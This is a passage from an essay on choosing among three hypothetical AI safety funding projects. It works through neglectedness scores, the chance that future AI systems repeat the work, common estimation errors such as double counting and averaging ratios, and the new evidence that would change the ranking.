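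A repeated result may also keep some of its value. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* discusses the view that most of the important safety work will happen just before the deadline, which would make work done now marginal. It suggests that people who say this may be short of ideas, but says the argument has some logic if AI systems come to dominate the research. Suppose that having the theory early lets those systems get further, so that it keeps 10% of its value even when they would have found it themselves. The useful share of C then rises from 10% to 19%, and its score rises to 0.95.

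Start-up costs could lower C's score. Besides learning the subject from scratch, people who take on a very neglected problem usually have to persuade others to care about it, as *A cause can be too neglected* points out. If these costs used up half of the $1 million, C would score only 0.25. Cotton-Barratt, however, expects returns at the very start of a field to be, if anything, higher than the logarithmic formula implies.

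A is a much clearer case, because it would have to be 77 times as effective per dollar as the calculation assumes to match B (0.77 ÷ 0.01). Ordinary research on instruction-following is very unlikely to be that much better than the average for its area. Someone who could improve the companies' own research might have a better chance. If companies didn't cut back in response, spending $1 million to make $1.54 billion of their research 1% more effective would do as much good as B. That would be hard, but it isn't an absurd goal for someone whose methods several large companies are likely to adopt.

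The funder could also try to find out how much others will spend on B before she chooses. B scores 1.4 if they spend $0.5 billion and 0.14 if they spend $5 billion, so she should prefer B in the first case and C in the second. If she knew which was true, her expected score would be (1.4 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.95, or 23% more than she gets by choosing B now. It may therefore be worth spending a few weeks asking governments and large donors about their plans.

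This gain can disappear if the two uncertainties are correlated. Suppose AI systems are certain to repeat C in the $5 billion case, perhaps because the deadline is late, and have an 80% chance of repeating it in the other. C then scores 0 in the first case and 1.0 in the second, so B is better in both and the funder learns nothing that would change her decision.

### Common errors

An assessor can easily count the same future work twice. In C's calculation, the 90% chance of repetition already covers the work of AI systems, so *r* has to leave it out. Suppose this work is worth $1.8 billion. The funder could instead add it to the $0.2 billion and remove the chance of repetition, which would give 1/2 = 0.5, the same as before. If she added it but kept the chance of repetition, she would get 0.05, ten times too low. To check for this, she can change her forecast of AI research and see which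 inputs change. If both *r* and the chance of repetition do, she is probably counting the work twice.

The same error can affect A. The 80% should include only the cuts that companies make *because* of the funder's project. If she chose 80% because companies will do plenty of similar research anyway, she has already counted that research in the $20 billion.

Using the average of *r*, the mistake described earlier, would wrongly put B behind C. B's average total is $2.75 billion, which would give it a score of 1/2.75 × 0.7 = 0.25. A single total that matches none of the cases the assessor thinks likely is a sign of this mistake.

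Averaging the ratio between two projects is just as misleading, as Cotton-Barratt warns. C is worth 0.36 times as much as B if others spend little on B, and 3.6 times as much if they spend a lot. The average of these ratios, about 2, makes C look twice as good as B. The correct method is to divide C's average value by B's, which gives 0.5 ÷ 0.77 = 0.65.

The scores also leave out personal fit. If a researcher would be twice as productive on C as on B, C is worth 1.0 to her and she should choose it. Fit is much less likely to make A her best choice, because she would have to be 77 times as productive on A as on B. An assessment that recommends the same project to everyone has probably ignored fit or given it too little weight. A commenter on *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* complained that 80,000 Hours had more or less guessed how much fit should count.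 The commenter thought some of its numbers, taken literally, implied that everybody should work on AI safety, even people who would be bad at it.

Other assessors treat the whole field as one problem. If the funder used the field's total of $25 billion for each of the three projects, A would score 0.008, B 0.028 and C 0.004. C would drop from second place to last, although it has the fewest funders. The error is easy to spot because every project has the same *r*. The essay on neglected solutions similarly notes that hundreds of millions of dollars a year go to preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter, but only a small fraction pays for ways to feed people if a nuclear winter happens.

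Dividing a field too finely causes the opposite error. The same essay claimed that only a few organisations worked on preserving rainforests, and a reader replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions of this kind. Another reader, who works in biotechnology, gave the example of a company that makes sensors from aptamers, molecules that bind to a chosen target. Few other companies make aptamer sensors, but the company faces massive competition from other kinds of test. Before deciding that B is neglected, the funder should likewise ask what regulators would use if B's tests didn't exist.

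*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* describes another mistake, treating the difficulty of a problem as known. If the funder were sure that C's problem would take between $200 million and $210 million to solve, adding $1 million to the first $200 million would seem to have a 10% chance of solving it. With the much wider range used above, the chance is about 0.04% before she allows for repetition. She should be suspicious of any small project that appears to have a good chance of solving a problem on which others have spent hundreds of millions without success.

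### When to recalculate

The choice between B and C is close enough that new evidence could reverse it. Each change in the table is enough to put C ahead if the other inputs stay the same.

| What the funder observes | Input to change | C overtakes B if it is |
|---|---|---|
| New AI systems still do poorly on open-ended theory | Chance that AI systems repeat C, now 90% | below 85% |
| A legislature approves money for outside tests, or a law requires companies to pay for them | Chance that others spend $5 billion on B, now 50% | above 71% |
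| Other funders cut their grants to testing groups that find new donors | Displacement for B, now 30% | above 55% |

B's lead would instead grow if a large donor started to fund theory, or if experts judged an AI system's theoretical paper to be good without knowing who wrote it.

If the deadline moves, the funder should recalculate everything, because several inputs will change together. With a much nearer deadline, others might have time to spend only $0.5 billion on B, and the chance that AI systems repeat C might fall to 70%. Both projects would then be more valuable, but C would narrowly lead, with a score of 1.5 to B's 1.4.

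A's ranking is far less sensitive to news about spending, because others' total investment in A would have to fall from $20 billion to about $260 million before A matched B. The funder should reconsider A mainly if she finds a team whose work could change how companies do their own research.

Results from the project itself matter too. A commenter on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* imagines an engineer who thinks there is a 25% chance that a bridge can meet a set of harsh requirements, and who would lower this below 10% after working on the design for a certain time without success. The funder could set a similar stopping point for C. Suppose the theory depends on a preliminary result that has a 50% chance of being provable, and that if it is provable, a year's work has a 60% chance of proving it. After a year without a proof, the chance that it is provable falls to 29%, and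 the funder should compare C with B again before paying for a second year.

A funder can repeat the calculation before each grant, but a researcher who has spent years training for one of these projects can't switch as easily. Another commenter on the essay about neglected solutions thinks specific solutions are often too narrow to plan a long-term career around, because the best ones change too much over five, ten or twenty years. Someone starting a doctorate may therefore benefit more from finding out which skills B and C share than from working out which project is slightly ahead this year.
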